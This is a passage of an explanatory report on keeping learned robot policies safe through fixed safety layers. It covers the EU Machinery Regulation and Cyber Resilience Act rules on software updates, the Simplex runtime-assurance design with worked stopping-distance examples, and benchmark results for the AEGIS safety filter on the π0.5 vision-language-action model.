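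The waiver does not cover hardware changes, which is a problem for a maker whose safety layer is in read-only code. The FCC has granted individual waivers for hardware changes to routers, but Squire Patton Boggs found no such requests for robots. For the robots on the list, a flaw in an updatable safety layer is therefore easier to repair lawfully than one in a read-only layer.

### Safety limits under the EU Machinery Regulation

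The FCC's waiver permits repairs but, unlike American vehicle recall law, does not require them. European law goes further with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The two do not overlap, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by the German testing company TÜV NORD, so a robot arm placed on the market one day earlier falls under the old directive.

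The regulation covers most industrial robots. It excludes most household appliances, such as robot vacuums, and machines designed specifically for military or police use. Its technical requirements are in Annex III, and two sections there directly concern software changes.

Section 1.1.9 covers corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate damage to software and data. The maker must identify safety-critical software and protect it adequately. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety-related software is installed, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, whether legitimate or not. A reliable version display would have made Ford's wrongly recorded repairs easier to catch. But malware that controls the machine can falsify the display, so the display is reliable only if the machine has a sound root of trust.

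Section 1.2.1 requires that control systems withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" and that a fault in their hardware or logic not create a hazard. Three further requirements affect the choice between freezing the software and updating it.

The maker must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during any learning phase. For example, a warehouse arm must not be able to raise its speed limit, even if it learns that exceeding the limit would let it work faster. If each new policy came with its own file of joint limits, the design would need a separate check to meet this rule.

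The machine must also log every version of safety software that anyone uploads after sale, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload. Authorities can request the log, but only to check that the machine complies with the annex. The Polish heat and power plant lost its logs when operators reset its controllers, so a robot maker should store this log where a factory reset cannot erase it. The five-year rule covers only safety software. Section 1.1.9 requires evidence of changes to the learned policy, but sets no period for keeping that evidence.

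The regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and space. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

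The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A policy that keeps learning in the customer's warehouse clearly fits the term. Many learned policies are harder to classify because their weights change only when the maker sends an update. If these policies do not count as self-evolving, the duty to allow correction does not apply to them.

The same uncertainty affects safety layers that contain a neural network, such as the stop controller that Long and colleagues trained. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. For machines outside the regulation's high-risk categories, the maker can do the assessment itself. A maker could argue that a trained network no longer evolves once nobody can change its weights. If authorities accept this, makers will have an incentive to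 freeze learned safety layers, even though such layers are harder to verify than a simple speed limit.

### When an update requires a new assessment

A change to a machine already on the market requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, it must meet four conditions:

1. Someone makes the change, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
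2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. Suppose a warehouse operator installs another company's policy on a robot arm. The new policy throws boxes instead of placing them, so the operator has to connect a new light curtain to the arm's safety controller. If the arm's maker had not planned for this, the operator must assess the arm again and declare that it complies. A private owner who modifies a machine for personal use has no such duties.

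The fourth condition narrows the definition. Adding a fence that isn't connected to the safety controller might not meet it, even if the new policy is more dangerous. An unplanned update that taught a humanoid to run probably would meet it if the robot then needed extra protection against falling.

Under the second condition, an update that the maker planned for is not a substantial modification, so makers can avoid repeated assessments. According to the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the original risk assessment should also address future software updates that the maker foresees. A maker could therefore plan for monthly policy updates when it first sells the robot.

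Nobody can examine a policy that does not exist yet, so a robot's maker can assess future policies only by relying on limits that hold whatever the policy does, such as a maximum speed or a boundary the arm cannot cross. A separate safety layer therefore has legal as well as technical value. If the layer stays the same and keeps any policy within those limits, the original assessment can remain valid through many updates.

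### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

A second European Union law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers security against attackers for almost any product with software that connects to other devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

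Makers must now report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents within 24 hours. The recitals give the example of a severe incident in which an attacker inserts malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. Makers do not have to report flaws that researchers find in good faith, so they would have to report a discovery like Laflamme's only if somebody exploited it.

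From December 2027, makers will also have to handle security flaws throughout a declared support period. This period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. According to the recitals, it should be longer for industrial equipment. Security updates must be free. A maker that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

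The threat of fines should persuade negligent makers to produce repairs. According to the recitals, products, especially consumer products, should be able to install security updates automatically, but users must be able to switch this off. The recitals exempt equipment whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, particularly in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations.

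This exemption makes sense in a warehouse, because a robot arm should not restart while someone is reaching into its cell. But it also means that owners of industrial robots will still have to choose to install software fixes, as owners of the Tricon did.

Under the act, makers should also deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. An owner could then repair a robot's Bluetooth code without accepting a new policy. Volvo owners would have benefited from a similar separation between the camera repair and the change to the brake pedal. But the act does not require makers to update the policy and the safety layer separately, so a maker could still change both in one feature update.

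The Cyber Resilience Act has its own security-based definition of a substantial modification. A software update can qualify if it changes the product's purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, or if it increases the cybersecurity risk. A security update that reduces the risk without changing the purpose does not qualify. The table applies both laws to four invented updates. No authority has ruled on cases like these.

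| Update | New assessment under the Machinery Regulation? | New assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a Bluetooth flaw | No | No |
| Planned grasping policy, within limits the maker has assessed | No | Probably not, unless it increases the security risk |
| Unplanned remote control by phone | Only if the robot then needs new physical protection | Probably, because it gives attackers a new way in |
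| Unplanned running skill for a humanoid | Probably, if the robot needs extra protection against falls | Possibly, if it changes the robot's intended purpose |

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026, including on substantial modification. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, but authorities will probably follow it. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an earlier draft of the guidance let makers reuse existing tests for the unchanged parts of a product, as long as they considered how the modified parts affected the whole. Under that draft, a maker that left its safety layer unchanged could avoid repeating many tests after a large policy update.

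The act's main rules do not apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A maker can repair a security flaw in an older robot without bringing it under these rules, but adding a major new feature might bring it under them. Some makers may therefore stop improving their older robots.

The act appears to allow frozen code in some cases. If a requirement is incompatible with a product, the recitals let the maker explain this in its risk assessment and deal with the risk in another way, such as limiting the product to trusted environments. A maker could easily justify a relay with no network connection, but would find it much harder to justify read-only code that checks every future update, because it would still have to handle the code's flaws throughout the support period.

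### Industry's complaint about complying twice

A robot arm with a network connection must comply with both laws, whose start dates are almost 11 months apart. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), machinery makers asked the Commission to delay section 1.1.9 and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. They argued that the technical standards would arrive only in late 2026, too late for makers to adapt their designs, and that firms would have to do similar work twice.

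The makers estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the basic design that several products share. The listed items add up to €1.33 million, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years. This estimate does not separate the cost of improving security from the cost of duplicating that work. For certain manufacturers, the paper attributes a further €5 million to duplication, but it itemises only a small part of that sum.

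The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act acknowledge its overlap with the Machinery Regulation. They say that meeting the act's requirements could help a maker meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the regulation, but the maker must demonstrate this and follow the assessment procedures of both laws. The Machinery Regulation also accepts certain European cybersecurity certificates as evidence of compliance with those two sections. Makers should need to build much of the protection only once, so the complaint about overlap is stronger for paperwork than for engineering.

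The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents 45 million members, opposed any delay. It argued that makers had known about the requirements for years, and that firms that had not prepared would not prepare if given more time. It also warned that buyers would struggle to tell protected machines from unprotected ones, and that the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover the same requirements.

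The unions have the better argument on safety, because a machine sold during an 11-month delay could still be working without the protection 20 years later. The makers' strongest point is that the standards are late, and a firm that guesses a requirement wrongly may have to redesign its controller.

### AI requirements moved to later rules

Industry had also sought a delay to the independent assessment of AI systems in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), an earlier version of the same appeal. According to the ETUC, the delay would have lasted at least 24 months after the Commission settled the subject in its guide to the regulation. The unions replied that the guide was already late, so the delay could be indefinite. They also said that assessment bodies could gain accreditation without waiting for standards.

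In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery, but it granted neither of industry's requests. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

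The cybersecurity sections and the rules on self-evolving machines still start in January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the AI obligations without eliminating them, and that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months, makers will have to design robots under the general safety rules without knowing the final AI requirements. A maker that freezes a learned safety layer in 2027 may need a redesign for later production to meet the 2028 rules.

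The amendment also revises the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, as well as those whose failure would endanger people or property. A learned policy that only moves boxes could qualify under the second part if the robot's arm is strong enough to injure someone. The maker might argue that the policy doesn't qualify because the safety layer protects people even when the policy fails. Whether the policy qualifies would then depend on how completely the layer prevents such failures from causing harm, which the maker would have to prove.

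### Whether fixed limits and correction conflict

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to set safety limits in advance, but also requires self-evolving machines to remain correctable at all times. Together, these requirements could seem to demand a safety layer that is both fixed and changeable.

The first duty mainly restricts the machine and the people who operate it, while the second mainly requires the maker to design a machine that can be corrected. A robot satisfies both if the maker can repair the limits but the robot's policy and users cannot loosen them.

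The division is not always clear, because Annex III defines an operator as anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs a machine, among other tasks. That includes a maker's own technician loading a new version of the safety layer. But the ban applies only to changes that could create a hazard, so it does not stop the technician from installing a sound repair.

A maker cannot always tell in advance whether a repair is sound. Volvo presumably believed its brake software was safe before releasing it. Under a rule that depends on the effects of a change, a maker needs strong evidence before release, and the evidence should be stronger for updates to the safety layer than for updates to the policy.

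It is less certain whether the correction duty allows a completely frozen safety layer. On a strict reading, "at all times" would rule out any layer whose flaws leave the owner waiting for a replacement part. On a looser reading, the maker could correct the robot by changing its policy or replacing the safety board. The looser reading is more plausible because the rule concerns the machine as a whole and does not mention remote updates. That reading would also allow a safety layer that technicians can change only with a physical key.

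The American and European rules could conflict much more directly. Suppose a Chinese company sells the same humanoid in both markets, and its American authorisation predates the listing. If it sells a robot in Europe on 11 December 2027, it would normally have to handle that robot's security flaws until at least December 2032. But on 1 January 2029 it could lose permission to send the same repairs to American owners, unless the FCC extends its waiver or makes it permanent.

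## A fixed fallback controller under a changing policy

A maker that wants one safety assessment to cover years of policy updates needs limits that hold whatever the policy does. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is designed to provide such limits. It combines an untrusted controller that does the useful work, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which controller's commands reach the motors. On a robot, the learned policy is the untrusted controller, and the fallback controller and switch together form the safety layer.

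### A design made for upgrades

The best-known account of the idea is Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a doctoral dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The design began as a way to make software updates less risky. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that never installed a proven process improvement. The last change to the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to risk another.

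Redundant computers that vote, like those in the Tricon, don't solve this problem. If engineers install a better program on one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they install it on two and it has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. Simplex avoids it by checking whether the machine stays within its limits, so two controllers can give different commands and both be acceptable.

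The 1995 design also runs a new controller on live data while the old one stays in control. The system switches to the new controller once its outputs have settled. To demonstrate the method, the researchers let an audience rewrite the software that was balancing an upside-down pendulum. The audience could improve the balancing but not make it worse, whatever bugs they added to the control program. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a standard process in chip manufacturing.

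*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with an example in which engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter items, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if somebody replaces the fast program with a different one or with a person.

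A robot's command usually has no correct answer to check against. Sha's solution is to check where the command would take the machine and allow the command if the fallback controller could still handle the machine from there. He gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has new and complex normal flight software and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older control laws can handle.

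Sha and colleagues argued that an architecture meant to support change must itself be able to change, and they made the components of Simplex replaceable. Simplex therefore does not require a fixed fallback controller, and a robot maker that freezes the safety layer is using the design more strictly than its inventors intended.

### Why the guarantee holds for every policy

The switch has to act before the machine breaks a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The switch therefore has to keep the machine inside an invariant safe set, a set of states within which the safety layer can always keep the machine.

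Take a wheeled warehouse robot that approaches a wall at 1.5 metres per second. It needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². It travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres before the brakes act and 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.375 metres while braking, so it needs 0.525 metres to stop. In general, a robot at distance *d* from the wall and speed *v* can still stop if

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*),

where *τ* is the reaction time and *b* is the braking deceleration. No new policy changes the 0.525 metres, because the figure depends only on the robot's speed, reaction time and brakes. The layer must also enforce 1.5 m/s as a top speed, since a policy could otherwise accelerate during the reaction time and need more room.

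In its simplest form, the switch repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It reads the machine's state and the policy's command.
2. It predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If that state is in the invariant safe set, it passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, it sends the fallback controller's command instead.

A machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Suppose the machine is in the set now. If the switch passes the policy's command, the next state is in the set, because the switch has just checked that it will be. If the switch uses the fallback controller, the next state is also in the set, because engineers have shown that this controller keeps the machine there from any state in the set. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

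This proof does not depend on how the policy works or what it is for, so it holds equally for a well-trained policy, a random number generator and a policy installed by an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. They use the term "runtime assurance" for Simplex and related methods that correct unsafe commands while a machine is operating.

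One such system, the collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, saved a pilot's life in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, the untrusted controller was the human pilot. The system uses the same recovery manoeuvre every time and starts it when the predicted recovery path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain.

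The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that people can program over the internet, is closer to a robot fleet with changing policies. Hobbs and colleagues explain that its operators could not realistically verify every program users submit. The laboratory instead runs each program through a safety filter that prevents collisions between the robots. Each submission is in effect a new policy, but the operators do not need a new proof for it.

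The Robotarium is an easy case because its filter uses a very simple model of how the robots move. An invariant safe set becomes much harder to calculate as the number of quantities needed to describe the machine grows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six such quantities. An arm with six joints has 12, an angle and a speed for each joint.

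For complex machines, the layer can avoid calculating the whole set in advance. Before it allows a command, it simulates the fallback controller from the state the command would lead to. If the simulated machine reaches a known safe state without breaking a limit, the layer allows the command. Otherwise, it carries out the last stopping plan that passed this check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback controller can then be an unverified neural network, because the layer checks each of its plans. A maker could use a learned stop controller for a humanoid in this way, but the guarantee would depend on an accurate simulation of the robot's balance and its contact with the floor.

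### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch between two controllers can be abrupt. Near the edge of the safe set, the policy and the fallback controller may alternate rapidly, which can wear out the motors. A filter based on a control barrier function intervenes more gradually. The function, *h*, is a number calculated from the machine's state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. In each cycle, the filter solves this problem:

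choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>policy</sub>‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

Here *u* is the command that goes to the motors and *u*<sub>policy</sub> is the command from the policy. The filter minimizes ‖*u* − *u*<sub>policy</sub>‖², so it picks the permitted command nearest to the policy's. The term d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes over time, which depends on *u* because the command affects how the machine moves. The designer chooses α, a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases as *h* increases.

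Well inside the safe set, α(*h*) is large, so the constraint lets *h* fall quickly and the policy has plenty of freedom. At the edge, α(*h*) is zero, so *h* cannot fall and the machine cannot leave the set. This works only if, in every state in the set, the motors can carry out some command that satisfies the constraint. Finding such an *h* is the hard part of the design.

If we ignore the warehouse robot's reaction time, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), which is the distance left after the robot brakes to a stop. If the command is an acceleration *a* towards the wall, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the constraint becomes *a* ≤ *b*(2*h*/*v* − 1). The table gives this limit for a robot moving at 1.5 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s².

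| Distance to the wall | *h* | Commands the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.125 m | Acceleration up to 1.5 m/s² |
| 1.125 m | 0.75 m | Steady speed or any braking |
| 0.75 m | 0.375 m | Braking at 1.5 m/s² or harder |
| 0.375 m | 0 | Full braking at 3 m/s² |

If the policy outputs a steady speed at 0.75 metres from the wall, the filter changes the command to braking at 1.5 m/s². If the policy is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter doesn't change the command. A switch would allow full speed until 0.375 metres and then brake as hard as possible. The gradual filter gives a smoother ride, but it starts slowing the robot three times as far from the wall.

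A new policy changes only *u*<sub>policy</sub> in the problem, so the constraint still keeps the robot off the wall as long as its value for *b*, the braking deceleration, is correct. A policy update can make that value wrong.

### An update that adds heavier loads

Suppose the maker releases a policy that can pick up heavier boxes. Carrying a heavy box, the robot can brake at only 2 m/s². It now needs 0.15 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 0.71 metres to stop, but the frozen layer still acts at 0.525 metres from the wall. The robot covers 0.15 metres while reacting and has 0.375 metres left for braking. It hits the wall at √(1.5² − 2 × 2 × 0.375) ≈ 0.87 metres per second, more than half its original speed.

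Nobody has attacked the robot or altered its safety layer, and every component has worked as intended. The proof is still valid, but it assumes better brakes than the robot has.

The maker could have frozen the cautious value of 2 m/s² from the start. The robot would then stop safely with heavy boxes, but throughout its working life it would stop about 0.19 metres earlier than necessary when lightly loaded. A top speed of 1.26 m/s would instead let the loaded robot stop within the original 0.525 metres. The maker could also freeze a weight limit and have the layer block any heavier lift, but this would rule out the new skill. Each option limits the robot, and the maker has to choose before knowing what later policies will do.

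### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on five premises:

- The layer has the last word on the motors.
- Its sensors are independent of the policy.
- Its model of the machine stays true.
- A safe state is always reachable.
- Engineers can write the hazard as a limit.

A policy update can break any of them, although separate hardware can largely protect the layer's control of the motors and its sensors.

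**Control of the motors.** Sha and colleagues required the untrusted software to communicate with the outside world, possibly including the motors and sensors, only through the safety unit. Otherwise, that software could bypass the unit. The layer must also act on time. If it shares a processor with the policy, a larger policy can delay it even if the policy has no bugs. If the warehouse robot's reaction time rises from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the robot needs 0.675 metres to stop, and a layer that acts 0.525 metres from the wall lets it hit the wall at about 0.95 m/s. The 1995 report suggests giving the safety unit a higher priority on the processor or monitoring how much processor time the other software uses.

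Even then, both programs depend on the same operating system and chip. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009), Bak, Chivukula and colleagues warn that errors in either can defeat a formally verified safety program. They propose designing the hardware and software together. Sha describes putting the verified controller on a programmable logic chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes a cheaper design that uses one ordinary processor. The researchers tested it by injecting faults into controllers for a pendulum and a laboratory helicopter. Separate hardware is the better choice for a frozen layer because a policy update cannot use up the layer's processor time.

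**Independent sensors.** If the layer gets its distance to the wall from the policy's own vision network, each update can change the layer's input. The new network may fail to detect a glass door, and the layer will then correctly calculate the stopping distance to something behind the door. A separate laser scanner avoids this dependence on the network, but an update can still block the scanner's view if it leads the robot to start carrying boxes in front of it.

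The layer also needs a safe response when its own sensors fail. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Doing nothing makes sense with a trained pilot in the cockpit, but on a robot it would leave an unverified policy in control. A wheeled robot should normally stop instead.

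**An accurate model.** The heavier boxes made the model inaccurate. Wear can do the same, even if the policy never changes. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) warn that Simplex may fail after physical damage because its safe set was calculated for an undamaged machine. Their example is a cart whose damaged wheels add friction.

RSimplex, an extension of the design, has a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behaviour has departed from the model. RSimplex switches to a robust fallback controller when the estimate passes a threshold or the machine is about to leave its safe set. The monitor's estimate stays valid whatever commands the untrusted controller sends, so a maker could freeze the monitor and still use it with later policies. But engineers must know in advance how large the departures can be, and the method assumes that sensors and motors do not fail. The method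 could cover heavier boxes only if the designers had allowed for enough extra weight.

In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Rai, Meier and Shih (2020) start with a cautious safe set and revise it as the robot learns how it actually moves. The robot loses less performance to caution, but its limits can now change even if the code that calculates them is fixed. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation would allow such revisions only if none could create a hazard.

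The model also covers the robot's surroundings. The warehouse robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 metres in that time. An update that sends the robot into aisles shared with people would therefore require a much larger stopping distance than engineers calculated for a wall.

A fallback controller needs a safe state that the machine can reach. For machines that cannot safely stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest alternatives such as a circular holding pattern for an aeroplane and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A layer with a properly calculated safe set keeps the policy out of states from which the machine cannot recover. A layer that only triggers a stop controller does not, which is why the learned humanoid stop failed so often during energetic movements.

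An update can also make a previously safe state dangerous. Auto GCAS does not activate during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be disastrous. Warehouse robots could face a similar problem if a new policy taught two of them to carry a long shelf together. If one stopped suddenly while the other kept moving, they might drop the shelf on someone. A safety layer frozen before anyone considered this task would still treat stopping as safe.

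The method needs a condition that the layer can calculate from its sensors, such as a distance of at least 30 metres between two aircraft. Limits on speed, force and position work well, but many hazards are hard to express as simple limits, including several in recalls of self-driving software. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of writing specifications as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. An update can also introduce a hazard that the fixed limits don't cover. For example, a robot that learns to pour hot drinks can scald somebody while obeying every limit on its arm.

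A maker can use these premises to decide which policy updates need a new safety analysis. If an update improves the robot's grip on the same boxes in the same aisles, the old proof probably still applies. If an update adds heavier loads, new tools, shared tasks or new workplaces, engineers need to check the premises again, even though the safety layer has not changed.

### Whether a permanent filter holds back better policies

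Oh and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, a frozen filter does not prevent a policy from reaching the best performance possible without a safety failure. In practice, the filter might still limit how good later policies can become.

Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It assumes a perfect filter, which changes a command if and only if the command could take the robot out of its largest invariant safe set. The policy trains and later runs with this filter. If the trained policy comes within a small amount ε of the best reward achievable with the filter, the filtered robot comes within ε of the best reward any policy can earn without ever failing.

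This holds because the perfect filter never changes a safe command, so it leaves the best safe policy unaltered, and it makes every other policy safe. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result among safe policies. A reckless policy might still earn more without the filter, for example by taking unsafe shortcuts near people, but the theorem's comparison includes only safe policies.

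The theorem also assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the robot's response to commands do not change over time. Oh and colleagues write that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of policies, as long as the robot's response to commands and the set of failures stay the same. Heavier boxes change the robot's response, and hot drinks add a new kind of failure, so the theorem no longer applies after the same updates that undermine the safety guarantee.

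Nobody has a perfect filter for a complex robot, so the researchers tested two approximations on a simulated wheeled robot. In one task it had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated a stop before allowing each command, and it prevented every safety violation in all five training runs of each task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that used no filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

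These results are encouraging for frozen filters, but the simulated robot could always make itself safe by stopping, which is harder for a humanoid. The theorem also does not cover overly cautious filters. If the warehouse robot's filter always assumes the weaker brakes, training cannot let the lightly loaded robot use those last 0.19 metres.

Too much caution can also reduce safety. The engineers who built Auto GCAS ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions, and this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Warehouse staff might likewise try to bypass a robot's safety layer if the robot kept stopping for no visible reason, and a maker that had frozen the layer could not adjust it.

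The theorem covers a policy's final performance but not how long training takes to reach it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) argues that abrupt filters can slow learning, which is consistent with the theorem. When a filter replaces several different unsafe commands with the same safe one, they all produce the same result, so the policy gets little information about how to improve.

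Under their method, AutoSafe, the robot carries out (1 − λ) times the policy's command plus λ times a safe controller's command, where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. In simulations, AutoSafe learned smoothly and matched or outperformed other safe-learning methods, and the researchers also used it to train a physical pendulum on a cart. But AutoSafe builds the safety mechanism into the policy and adjusts part of that mechanism during training, so a policy update could also change the safety mechanism. A maker could use AutoSafe for training and still put a separate frozen filter on the robot, but the theorem would cover that combination only if the policy also trained with the frozen filter.

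A policy needs to run with the same filter it was trained with, which is a modest argument for freezing the filter. The maker can then train each new policy against the one filter that every robot in the fleet has. If the filter can be updated and some owners skip updates, a policy that works smoothly with one version may trigger constant corrections from another.

### Why the policy still has to be good

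Hobbs and colleagues' guarantee covers any main controller, but they warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in safety and that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is a mathematical result about a model, because a real safety layer sometimes fails.

The number of accidents therefore depends on how often the policy needs correcting. Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98%. If a robot's safety layer also works in 98 of every 100 emergencies, it fails about once in 50 years under a policy that causes one emergency a year, and about once in 50 days under a policy that causes one a day. A bad policy also keeps the robot near the edge of its safe set, where small errors in the braking figure or the sensors matter most.

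The safety layer adds parts that can fail and software that an attacker can target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple main controller can do the job. Someone also has to verify the layer. Simple switching rules and preplanned recovery manoeuvres make verification easier, which matters most if the maker freezes the layer.

A maker can use the layer to judge each new policy. Auto GCAS records data every time it activates. If a robot's layer did the same, the maker could compare the number of corrections per hour before and after an update, starting with a small group of robots. A sharp rise would be a good reason to withdraw the policy, even if the layer had prevented every accident so far. But the maker could not detect the problem with the heavier boxes from this count, because a layer with the wrong braking figure would intervene too late but no more often than before.

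## Safety filters tested on vision-language-action models

The warehouse robot's stopping rule needs only the distance to a wall, which a laser scanner can measure. A filter for a robot arm on a cluttered table also needs information about which objects the arm must avoid and which one it is supposed to pick up. Since late 2025, researchers have built several filters for this problem and tested most of them on π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence.

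### One ellipsoid for the gripper and one for the obstacle

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a filter named AEGIS to π0.5 without retraining the model. Before the arm moves, AEGIS locates the main obstacle in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives a camera picture and the robot's instruction. It names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
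2. An object detector finds the named object in the picture.
3. Depth cameras convert that part of the picture into points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

The filter then runs 20 times a second. It calculates *h*, the distance between the two ellipsoids, and applies the control barrier constraint with α(*h*) = 10*h*. The gripper may therefore approach a stationary obstacle at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away.

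Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks with household objects as obstacles, to test AEGIS. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it across the arm's path, and they ran each version 50 times. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) later used AEGIS as a baseline on the same tasks. The table gives results as shares of 1,600 runs.

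| Experiment | Collisions, π0.5 alone | Collisions, with AEGIS | Tasks completed, π0.5 alone | Tasks completed, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% | 27.0% | 49.1% | 68.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | 83.4% | 30.8% | 60.0% | 64.9% |

In all three experiments, AEGIS removed nearly two thirds of the collisions. This agreement is reassuring, especially as Wilkinson and colleagues counted collisions differently and told the filter which object was the obstacle. The arm also completed more tasks, partly because π0.5 alone often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. But in the longest tasks, which chain several goals together, Hu and colleagues saw success fall from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter.

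A collision in almost a third of runs is still far too many for a robot working near people. Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. But their software can violate this condition by discarding points that belong to the object. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to collisions by other parts of the arm, which AEGIS does not guard.

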